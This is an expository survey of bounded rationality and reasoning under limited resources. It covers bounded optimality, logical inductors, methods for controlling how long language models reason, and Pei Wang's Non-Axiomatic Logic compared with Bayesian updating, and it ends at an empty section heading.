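Russell and Subramanian found the best programs for a simple kind of machine that has a set of decision rules. Each rule takes a fixed time and recommends an action of known expected quality. The machine runs some of the rules in sequence, then takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. In their example, rule 1 takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

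With a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time, which is rule 2 for a deadline of 6 seconds. If there is no deadline but every second of delay reduces utility, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the machine receives a signal when it arrives, a program's expected quality is the quality of its best finished rule at each stage, weighted by the chance of an interruption at that stage.

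| Program | Finishing times | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 2 s and 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 2 s and 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

No program does better than 0.25. Adding the most accurate rule does not improve the best programs because the deadline is too likely to arrive before the rule finishes.

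A more realistic case is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters. It has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives, and the letters arrive at irregular intervals. Russell and Subramanian simulated a choice of 40 neural networks, in which the slower networks were more accurate. They compared the best single network with the best sequence of networks, in which a quick first network gives the machine an answer to use if the next letter comes early. Both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the intervals became more variable. Russell and Subramanian assumed the curve relating speed to accuracy, so the 7% is an estimate of the possible gain, not a measurement from a working sorter.

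Finding the best sequence was manageable because these programs are only lists of rules. The time Russell and Subramanian's general method needs grows with the rules' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of rules. No comparable method exists for searching all the programs that fit in a computer's memory, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer kinds of program.

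### Allowing a constant factor

They therefore defined a weaker standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. A sorting method counts as optimal if, for long enough lists, its running time is never more than some constant multiple of any rival's. A rival can be twice as fast, as long as the ratio between their running times doesn't keep growing as the lists get longer.

A program *l* is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are a constant *k* and a level of complexity *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀,

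*V**(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V**(*l*′, *M*, *n*).

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, or given *k* times as much memory, and *V** is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity *n*. On a machine *k* times faster, the program does at least as well as any rival in the worst case, and the same *k* has to work for every rival and every level of complexity. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the deadlines in the environment don't change.

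With this slack, Russell and Subramanian could build one program that works for any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules above, nothing fits into 1 second, rule 1 is best for both 2 and 4 seconds, and rule 3 is best for 8. On a machine four times as fast, this program finishes rule 1 after half a second and rule 3 after 2.75 seconds. Running rule 1 and then rule 2 on the original machine takes 2 seconds for the first answer and 7 for the second, and never has a better answer ready than the combined program does. The factor of four comes from the shorter runs, which can take as long in total as the last one, and from the deadline the program prepares for, which may be up to twice as long as the real one.

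If delay reduces utility but there is no deadline, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, which is Simon's term. They calculate the level from the utility function, whereas Simon's chooser adjusts it through experience.

The standard's weakness is that *k* can be any constant. A program that needs a machine a million times faster still qualifies, but Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with a qualifying program only if *k* were not enormous.

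### Resource-rational people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use similar ideas to explain human thinking. Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, assumes that the mind makes good use of limited computing power. According to *MGV*, the method models metacognition as weighing costs against benefits. Researchers work out which way of thinking would be best given the costs, then compare it with what people do.

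Some apparent mistakes can be sensible once the cost of thinking is counted. In the earlier example, a person who takes A without examining B misses a better option 30% of the time. That person is doing as well as possible if thinking costs 2, but is thinking too little if it costs 0.5. The theory therefore predicts that people will examine B more often when time costs less, which an experimenter can test by varying that cost.

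Researchers can model planning itself as a series of decisions, called a meta-level Markov decision process. The state is the planner's current beliefs. At each step, the planner either performs another computation, which has a cost, or stops and acts, which earns the expected value of the chosen action. This model can correctly value a quick check that is useful only because of what it leads to, like the one in the earlier example.

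The approach needs independent evidence about costs. A researcher who chooses the cost of thinking after seeing the behaviour can make almost any amount of thought look optimal, just as an observer who can choose any utility function can describe anything as a maximiser.

### Language models that learn how long to reason

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes computation to produce, so the length of the text is a rough measure of how much computation the model has used.

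Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's performance. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a range of models on ten tasks that required logical reasoning or keeping track of a changing state, and found that performance peaks at a critical length of reasoning. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested five models on six benchmarks and also found diminishing returns from longer reasoning, and sometimes lower accuracy, which it attributes to accumulating errors and drift in meaning. In the example of actions A and B, extra thinking could waste time but never led to a worse choice, whereas it can make these models perform worse even when time doesn't matter.

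According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning matters mainly for questions that the model can partially solve. On these, accuracy is highest near the average length of the model's correct answers. This fits the idea of the value of computation, because more reasoning has little chance of changing the result when a model is almost sure to get a question right or almost sure to get it wrong.

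Developers usually try to control how long a model reasons through reinforcement learning, most simply by adjusting the reward according to the number of tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* found that rewards for short reasoning sometimes led to longer outputs, and that rewards for long reasoning eventually made the models repeat themselves in cycles. A token count is a poor substitute for the value of computation because it measures how much the model thinks, not what the thinking achieves.

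Other methods adapt the length of the response to the difficulty of the question. *PACE* (2026) describes two. AdaptThink trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly, and DAST gives each question a token budget. Such training can be unstable because the responses differ so much in length. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) addresses this by regulating how much responses of different lengths contribute to each model update.

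A model may also have to divide one budget among several problems. Suppose it has 1,000 tokens for three problems worth one point each. The first needs 900 tokens and the others need 400 each. A model that starts with the first problem earns one point, while a model that skips it earns two. To choose well, the model has to predict how many tokens each problem needs before it starts. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this in two stages. The model first learns to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether to attempt it, and then practises with a strict overall budget. In mathematics, its score was up to 417% higher than that of the strongest alternative built on the same model. That figure comes from tests with tight budgets, where a model that allocates tokens badly may score close to zero, so it is weak evidence of the benefit when tokens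 are plentiful.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) argues that models explore too few possibilities by default, and rewards longer reasoning during training. This is compatible with the work on shorter reasoning, since a model can think too little about one problem and too much about another.

A separate component can also control when the system stops reasoning. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning and adds a controller that reassesses during reasoning whether to continue. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) explicitly decides which piece of work to do next. With three leading models and four benchmarks, it outperformed agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more computation rather than from better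 choices about what to compute.

*Thinking Before Thinking* adds that in long runs the decision about what to do "becomes work in its own right", which starts the regress. The paper deals with this much as Russell and Subramanian proposed, by comparing whole systems, counting the computation their metareasoning uses, and keeping the one that scores higher. Such comparisons can show that one design is better than another, but not that the better one is close to the best program the hardware could run.

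### Believing before calculating

Limited computation also affects what an agent can reasonably believe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Under the laws of probability, whatever follows from a statement must be at least as probable as the statement. An agent that is certain of the rules of arithmetic would therefore have to be certain of the digit before doing any calculation. The assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs is called *logical omniscience*.

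The usual coherence arguments lead to the same requirement. A bookmaker can win money for certain from an agent with uncertain beliefs about mathematics just by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't. By that standard, anyone who offers even odds on a digit they haven't calculated is irrational.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the standard so that a finite reasoner can meet it. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 0.5 must buy and sell shares in it at 50 cents. A slow theorem prover publishes a longer list of proved statements each day.

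A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited profits at limited risk. More exactly, the trader's holdings have a value each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the statements proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits it. "Efficiently" means that the computing time the trader needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

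Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover publishes the statement on day 10. By then the trader has risked at most $5. Afterwards, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to pay $1, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without end.

A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved on its own. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10.

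### What a logical inductor learns

A market that meets the criterion is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of its properties by showing that a trader could exploit any market without them. For example, the price of each statement must converge, because if it kept moving below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability, with every provable statement at $1 and every disprovable one at $0.

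A logical inductor can learn the right prices for theorems before they are proved, which a method that simply waits for each proof cannot do. For example, a slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each input *n*, the statement that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program for an extremely long time. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* nevertheless approaches $1 as *n* grows. If it repeatedly fell below 95 cents, a trader could keep buying these shares and collecting $1 when the proofs arrived. Similarly, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

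Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm combines the strategies of a growing list of traders into one large trader, limiting each trader's losses and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader could gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars from its trades on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. These daily gains never add up to more than $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

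Such prices exist only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If it has to change its orders gradually, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it doesn't trade.

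The algorithm is far too slow to use. It searches by brute force through possible lists of prices until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They call the method theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of the computation it will need for a given task.

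Its guarantees are also about the long run. The market would still meet the criterion if someone replaced its prices on the first million days with nonsense. No one can calculate in general how long to wait. If a computer could work out, for any provable statement and any margin, the day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, it could also decide whether any given statement is provable, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

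The probabilities a logical inductor assigns improve as it runs, but it too has no way to focus its computation on the statements that matter for a decision.

### Learning to choose without calculating everything

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar approach to decisions. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose, but nobody can calculate it. If the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the sensible choice seems to be 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that explains why.

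Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then learns the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. It never finds out what the other options would have paid. The agent also has a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

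- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards. If *e*ₜ is the estimate and *r*ₜ the reward in round *t*, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ must have no positive limit.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis's record on those tests, the sum of rewards minus promises, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

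An agent could satisfy the first requirement by always estimating 0 and choosing badly. Coverage prevents this, because an agent with such low estimates would have to reject hypotheses whose promised rewards materialise.

A series of bets on remote digits of π shows how the requirements work together. In each round the agent can take a certain payment *x*, which varies, or bet on a new digit. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and promises *x*. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least *x* from some round on. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record improves with testing and the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too.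 Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise the estimate to the larger of *x* and 0.5.

Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the payment when *x* is above 0.5 and the bet when *x* is below 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent ends up choosing like an expected-utility maximiser that gives each digit a probability of one half, although the theory never requires the agent to assign probabilities.

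Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(*n* × *i*²) for the *i*th hypothesis in round *n*, so that the agent never permanently stops testing it. Each hypothesis's allowances shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

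The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. The extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent can't cover every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit and also stay within that limit itself.

Their theory also covers environments that predict the agent. Suppose one option is worth 0.5, and the other is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second instead. If it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the first. No agent can therefore be logically omniscient and choose the best option here. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns from experience that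 the second option is worth 0 whenever the agent chooses it, and comes to choose the first in almost every round.

The agent also avoids sure losses, but only in the long run. If some option is certain to give a reward of at least 0.5 and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least 0.5. It may choose badly in the first million rounds, because a finite number of bad rounds doesn't affect the long-run average. The requirements also concern only the reward in the current round, so an agent can meet them while ignoring how its choice affects later decisions.

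Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might meet. They accept guarantees that hold only in the limit so that they can give a general method of building the agent. Russell and Subramanian's standard applies to an agent's performance over a finite life, but nobody knows how to find the program that meets it, except for simple machines like the mail sorter.

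## Reasoning from limited evidence: non-axiomatic logic

Russell and Subramanian begin with a utility function and ask which program a finite machine should run, whereas Pei Wang begins with the shortage of time and knowledge. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", so a system that always had enough of both would not need intelligence in this sense.

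### Intelligence as adaptation

A machine might resemble the human mind by copying the structure of the brain, behaving as people do, solving the same hard problems, performing the same separate functions (such as learning and planning), or following the same general principle. Wang chooses the last approach and places Simon, Russell and Hutter in the same group. All four look for one principle of rational behaviour, but they disagree about what it is.

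Wang objects to defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve, because this ignores how the system solves them. A computer that played perfect chess by listing every continuation would solve a very hard problem, yet people don't usually regard exhaustive search as intelligent. And if "intelligent" tasks are those that only people can do, a task stops counting as intelligent once a computer can do it.

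AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but it falls outside Wang's definition because its computation is unlimited. A program that adapts sensibly could meet Wang's definition even if it lost to a specialised program at every task it was given.

Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Wang judges a definition by whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. These aims can conflict, and Wang accepts that researchers weigh them subjectively. He also expects most people to doubt any general principle of intelligence until they see a convincing system built on it. NARS isn't yet such a system, and his overview of the project, *NARS*, describes its working examples as proofs of concept that cover only simple cases.

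### Why no belief can be an axiom

The Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR, has three parts.

- *Finite capacity*: the system has limited memory and processing power.
- *Real time*: tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer may lose its value if it comes late.
- *Openness*: the designer can't foresee what the tasks will be about. Anything that the system's language can express may come up, including information that contradicts what the system already believes.

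A tournament chess program meets only the first two conditions. It has a clock and limited memory, but its only task is to play chess. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is similar, because its designer knows that the next task will be to sort another letter.

An axiom is a statement that a reasoner accepts without evidence and never gives up. A system open to new input can't have axioms about the world, because the next input may count against any of them. It also lacks the capacity and time to check all its beliefs for conflicts before using them. In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement, so a system that believed both "swans fly" and "swans don't fly" could derive anything. Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) instead treats the two reports as positive and negative evidence for one statement. The conflict doesn't spread to unrelated beliefs, because NAL's basic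 rules combine only premises that share a term.

*Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) makes an exception for mathematics and definitions, which it treats as conventions that evidence can't directly revise. The inference rules are fixed too, so "non-axiomatic" describes only the system's beliefs about the world.

### Counting evidence

Wang's list of publications, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, gives the second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2025) as the current definition of the logic. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) restates the core of the logic before extending it.

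The basic statement has the form *S* → *P*, which means *S* is a kind of *P*, as in "swan → bird". Wang calls this relation *inheritance*. The *extension* of a term is everything that inherits from it, such as its instances. Its *intension* is everything it inherits from, such as its properties. If knowledge were complete, *S* → *P* would be true exactly when every instance of *S* is an instance of *P* or, equivalently, when *S* has every property of *P*.

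A real system knows only some of the instances and properties, and they may disagree. NAL therefore counts them as evidence:

- An instance of *S* is positive evidence for *S* → *P* if it is also an instance of *P*, and negative evidence if it isn't.
- A property of *P* is positive evidence if *S* has it too, and negative evidence if *S* lacks it.

A black crow is positive evidence that crows are black, and a white crow is negative evidence. Let *w*⁺ be the amount of positive evidence and *w* the total amount. The truth-value ⟨*f*; *c*⟩ of the statement consists of two numbers:

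*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*),

where *k* is a constant, usually 1. The frequency *f* is the share of the evidence that is positive. After one black crow it is 1, and after 10,000 black crows it is still 1, although the second belief is much better supported. The confidence *c* captures the difference, since it is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9999 in the second.

Wang defines the confidence *c* as the ratio of the evidence the system has now to the evidence it will have after *k* more units. A ratio to all future evidence would always be zero, because the future has no end. With *k* = 1, three black crows out of four give ⟨0.75; 0.80⟩, because four observations are 80% of five. The frequency will fall to 0.6 if the fifth crow isn't black and rise to 0.8 if it is. The width of this range, 0.2, is 1 − *c*. A confidence of 0.80 therefore describes how much one more observation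 could move the frequency, not the probability that the frequency is right.

The system rarely counts crows. A user may enter "crow → black" with a confidence of 0.9, which has the same weight as nine observations. Xu compares the ideal count to a physical unit, which fixes the meaning of a measurement even when nobody checks the object directly against the standard.

NAL also distinguishes falsehood from ignorance. If all the evidence contradicts a statement, its frequency *f* is 0 and its confidence *c* is above 0. If the system has no evidence about the statement, *c* is 0 and *f* is undefined.

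To choose between two uncertain statements, the system needs a single number. Wang calls it the *expectation*:

*e* = *c* × (*f* − ½) + ½ = (*w*⁺ + *k*/2) / (*w* + *k*).

Low confidence pulls the expectation towards ½. With *k* = 1, one success in one trial gives 0.75 and three successes in four trials give 0.70, so the system prefers the first. With *k* = 4, the values are 0.60 and 0.625, so it prefers the second. A larger *k* makes the system more cautious. Wang calls *k* a "personality parameter" and sees no single best value for it.

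### Revision, deduction and induction

*Revision* combines evidence from different sources. If one observer has seen four crows, three of them black, and another has seen one black crow, their truth-values are ⟨0.75; 0.80⟩ and ⟨1; 0.50⟩. Together they have seen four black crows out of five, so *f* = 4/5 = 0.80 and *c* = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The confidence rises even when the sources disagree, because the result is based on more evidence. The order of the reports does not affect the result.

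*Deduction* follows a chain. Suppose 80% of the animals at a shelter are dogs and 90% of dogs are noisy:

- shelter animal → dog ⟨0.8; 0.9⟩
- dog → noisy animal ⟨0.9; 0.9⟩

The conclusion is "shelter animal → noisy animal". Its frequency is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its confidence is the product of all four numbers, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58. A longer chain would weaken the conclusion further.

*Induction* generalises from a shared example. Wang's overview gives the premises "swan → bird" and "swan → swimmer", each with the truth-value ⟨1; 0.9⟩. Swans are evidence that birds swim. The amount of evidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the conclusion "bird → swimmer" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81 / 1.81 ≈ 0.45.

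*Abduction* is inference from a shared property. If seabirds swim and gulls swim, gulls may be seabirds, again with a confidence of about 0.45. The low confidence is appropriate, because by the same rule "trout swim" would imply that trout may be seabirds.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | *S* → *P* from two sources | *S* → *P* | *w*⁺ = *w*₁⁺ + *w*₂⁺; *w* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ |
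| Deduction | *M* → *P*, *S* → *M* | *S* → *P* | *f* = *f*₁*f*₂; *c* = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂ |
| Induction | *M* → *P*, *M* → *S* | *S* → *P* | *w*⁺ = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂; *w* = *f*₂*c*₁*c*₂ |
| Abduction | *P* → *M*, *S* → *M* | *S* → *P* | *w*⁺ = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂; *w* = *f*₁*c*₁*c*₂ |

Induction is weaker than deduction because the shared term counts as at most one piece of evidence. Even if the system is certain that swans are birds and that swans swim, it has learnt about only one kind of bird. With *k* = 1, the confidence of a single induction can't exceed 0.5, whereas that of a deduction approaches 1 as its premises become certain.

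Repeated inductions can still build a strong belief. Gulls provide another 0.81 units of evidence that birds swim, which raises the confidence to 1.62 / 2.62 ≈ 0.62. Crows, which don't swim, then add 0.81 units of negative evidence, so the frequency falls to 0.67 while the confidence rises to 0.71. A NAL statement summarises experience and can have exceptions, so a bird that can't swim lowers the statement's frequency without refuting it. In Karl Popper's philosophy of science, by contrast, one counterexample refutes a universal law.

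Wang derives these formulas by deciding what should follow when each premise is wholly true, wholly false or unknown, and then extending the result to values between 0 and 1, so that "and" becomes multiplication, for example. These decisions involve judgement, and at least one has changed. In the 2001 version of deduction, a fully negative premise combined with a fully positive one gave a fully negative conclusion. From "fish swim" and "whales aren't fish", the system would have concluded that whales don't swim. In the present formula that conclusion has zero confidence, because the premises provide no evidence about whether whales swim.

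### Nine layers

Wang builds the logic in nine layers, each adding to the language and rules of the one before. He first defines an ideal version of each layer, which assumes complete knowledge and has only two truth values, true and false. He then replaces these with truth values based on evidence.

| Layer | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NAL-1 | inheritance between simple terms | Swans are birds. |
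| NAL-2 | similarity, individuals and properties | Tweety is a bird. |
| NAL-3 | intersections and differences of terms | Penguins are birds that swim. |
| NAL-4 | relations between several things | Cats eat mice. |
| NAL-5 | statements about statements, with "if", "and", "or" and "not" | If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety swims. |
| NAL-6 | variables | Whatever is a penguin swims. |
| NAL-7 | events in time | Thunder follows lightning. |
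| NAL-8 | operations and goals | To get light, press the switch. |
| NAL-9 | observation and control of the system's own reasoning | I haven't found an answer yet. |

Truth-values work the same way in every layer. An implication, for example, gains positive evidence when its condition and consequence are both true, and negative evidence when the condition is true but the consequence is false. From NAL-8 on, the system can act, and each goal has a desire-value with the same two components as a truth-value.

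The design used one format for all kinds of uncertainty from early on. Wang, in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic* (1994), says the logic can represent randomness, fuzziness and ignorance together. In the bird example, randomness appears when some birds swim and others don't, and fuzziness appears when a penguin has some typical properties of birds but lacks others. Both affect the frequency, and ignorance lowers the confidence.

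### Wang's objection to Bayesian belief

A *Bayesian* reasoner gives each statement a probability. When it learns that *E* is true, it replaces its probability for a hypothesis, P(*H*), with P(*H* | *E*), the probability of *H* given *E*. This is called *conditionalisation*. Wang's *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) and *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) both argue that conditionalisation isn't a general method for revising beliefs.

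The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of information behind a probability. The *explicit condition* is the statement *E* on which the reasoner conditionalises. The *implicit condition* is everything that went into the initial probabilities, such as statistics, expert estimates and general principles. Suppose a designer sets the probability that a bird can fly at 0.9 after reading a survey. The survey is an implicit condition. If a second survey later finds that 60% of birds can fly, the reasoner can learn from it by conditionalisation only if the new information meets three requirements:

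- It must be a statement that is simply true or false, whereas "60% of birds can fly" gives a degree to the statement that birds fly.
- It must belong to the set of statements to which the reasoner assigned probabilities at the start.
- Its initial probability must not have been 0.

The first survey didn't have to meet any of these requirements. Wang concludes that a Bayesian system may be unable to learn later what its designer could easily have told it at the beginning. If the set of statements is finite, the system also runs out of things to learn. Once it has learnt *A*, it can't learn *A* or its negation as a new fact, so it can learn fewer than half as many new facts as there are statements in the set.

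Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that relaxes the first requirement. If new information changes the probability of *A* to *m*, the rule gives every other statement *x* the probability

P′(*x*) = P(*x* | *A*) × *m* + P(*x* | not *A*) × (1 − *m*).

But *m* replaces the old probability of *A*. Suppose a reasoner has seen 1,000 birds, 900 of which could fly, and then hears from someone who has seen two, one of which could fly. If *m* is 0.5, the new probability is 0.5, regardless of the first 1,000 birds. In NAL the combined frequency is 901 / 1,002, or about 0.899. Wang calls replacing the old value *updating* and combining the evidence *revision*, and argues that general-purpose reasoning usually needs revision.

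He traces the problem to the use of one number to represent a belief. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the reasoner has no idea, or that it has seen 1,000 coin tosses and half were heads. The next toss should change the first belief a lot and the second very little, but the number is 0.5 in both cases. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) describes a related complaint by the philosopher John Norton, who argues that Bayesianism handles ignorance badly because it can't distinguish neutral from disconfirming evidence.

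### How a Bayesian can answer

A Bayesian can reply that the reasoner should hold probabilities for all the possible frequencies, not just for the next bird. It would usually do this with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. A reasoner that knows nothing about a coin might start with *a* = *b* = 0.5, which gives a wide curve. After 500 heads and 500 tails, both parameters are 500.5 and the curve is narrow. The probability of heads on the next toss, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is 0.5 in both cases, but the parameters still record the amount of evidence, which is the information Wang says the reasoner lacks.

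The agreement with NAL goes further. If *a* and *b* both start at *k*/2, the probability of success on the next trial is

(*w*⁺ + *k*/2) / (*w* + *k*),

which is exactly Wang's formula for the expectation. For a single statement and separate observations, the two methods store the same information and place the same bets. Revision in NAL corresponds to adding the successes and failures from two sources. The constant *k* becomes the weight of the Bayesian's initial opinion, and with *k* = 2 the reasoner starts by treating every frequency as equally likely.

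Wang had considered a similar, earlier reply from the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who proposed using the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to show how much an expectation might change. Wang objected that if every trial has the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero, whether there were two trials or a million. This is true, but the standard deviation of the Beta distribution still falls as such trials accumulate. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.5, it is 0.25 after one success in one trial and about 0.007 after 100 successes in 100.

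Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, suggested measuring confidence by how much a probability would vary with what the reasoner might learn next. Wang replied that this covers only possibilities the reasoner already represents. The Beta distribution has the same limitation. A reasoner with a distribution for "birds fly" and no concept of a penguin can't conditionalise on its first report about penguins. Its designer can add statements about penguins, but conditionalisation doesn't determine the new probabilities. Solomonoff's method avoids the problem by including every computable hypothesis from the start, but it requires a calculation that no machine can finish.

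The Beta calculation also assumes that successes occur at a constant underlying rate. Course notes on Wang's university website, *Artificial General Intelligence*, reject such assumptions for an open system, because we can't tell from an observed frequency whether it will converge. NAL can define *f* and *c* without a constant rate, but the two numbers only summarise past experience, and no theorem guarantees that the future will resemble it.

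Some researchers use two-part truth-values within probability theory, as Ben Goertzel does in Probabilistic Logic Networks, a rival to NAL. In *Considering confidence values of formulas*, a mailing-list discussion from 2021, Goertzel explains that the networks' confidence values concisely describe second-order probability distributions (probabilities of probabilities). Wang's strongest claim is therefore that one number per statement is too little, which doesn't imply that the two numbers must lie outside probability theory.

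### What the local formulas leave out

Bayesians have their own objections to NAL. Each of its rules calculates a conclusion only from the truth-values of the premises, so it can't take account of how the premises are connected. In the shelter example, the premises have the same truth-values however noisy the shelter's dogs are, so the rule always multiplies 0.8 by 0.9. The result makes sense if the shelter's dogs are as noisy as dogs elsewhere, but it is too low if owners take dogs there because they bark too much, and far too high if the shelter accepts only quiet dogs.

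Penguins show how such an error spreads. From "penguin → bird" ⟨1; 0.9⟩ and "bird → flyer" ⟨0.9; 0.9⟩, deduction gives "penguin → flyer" ⟨0.9; 0.73⟩, which has the weight of about 2.7 observations. Suppose the system has also observed nine penguins, none of which flew. Revision combines these observations with the deduced conclusion and gives a frequency of about 0.21. A Bayesian whose model treats penguins as a special case could give the nine direct observations priority over the general rule. In NAL, the mistaken inference keeps its weight until further observations outweigh it. If the system had observed 99 flightless penguins instead of nine, the frequency would be about 0.02.

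A reasoner can also count the same evidence twice. If two beliefs rest on the same nine observations, adding them would produce eighteen and raise the confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 without any new information. NARS therefore checks for shared sources, and when it detects an overlap, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of combining the two. Wang explains that a system with limited resources can't work out how much each piece of evidence contributed.

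This safeguard can leave evidence unused. If one belief rests on observations 1 to 9 and another on observations 5 to 13, the system uses only nine of its thirteen observations. The check also depends on the information the system has about its sources. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the system will treat them as independent unless it has information showing that they share a source.

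A Bayesian can represent all these connections, but the representation may be enormous. A complete set of probabilities for *n* yes-or-no statements needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, more than a billion for 30 statements. Bayesian networks need far fewer when many statements don't directly affect one another, but someone has to find or assume that structure. NAL needs two numbers for each belief and a few multiplications for each inference. It handles dependence less accurately so that it can reason about anything at short notice. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how strongly the premises in actual tasks depend on one another, which can't be determined from the definitions alone.

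### Linda the bank teller

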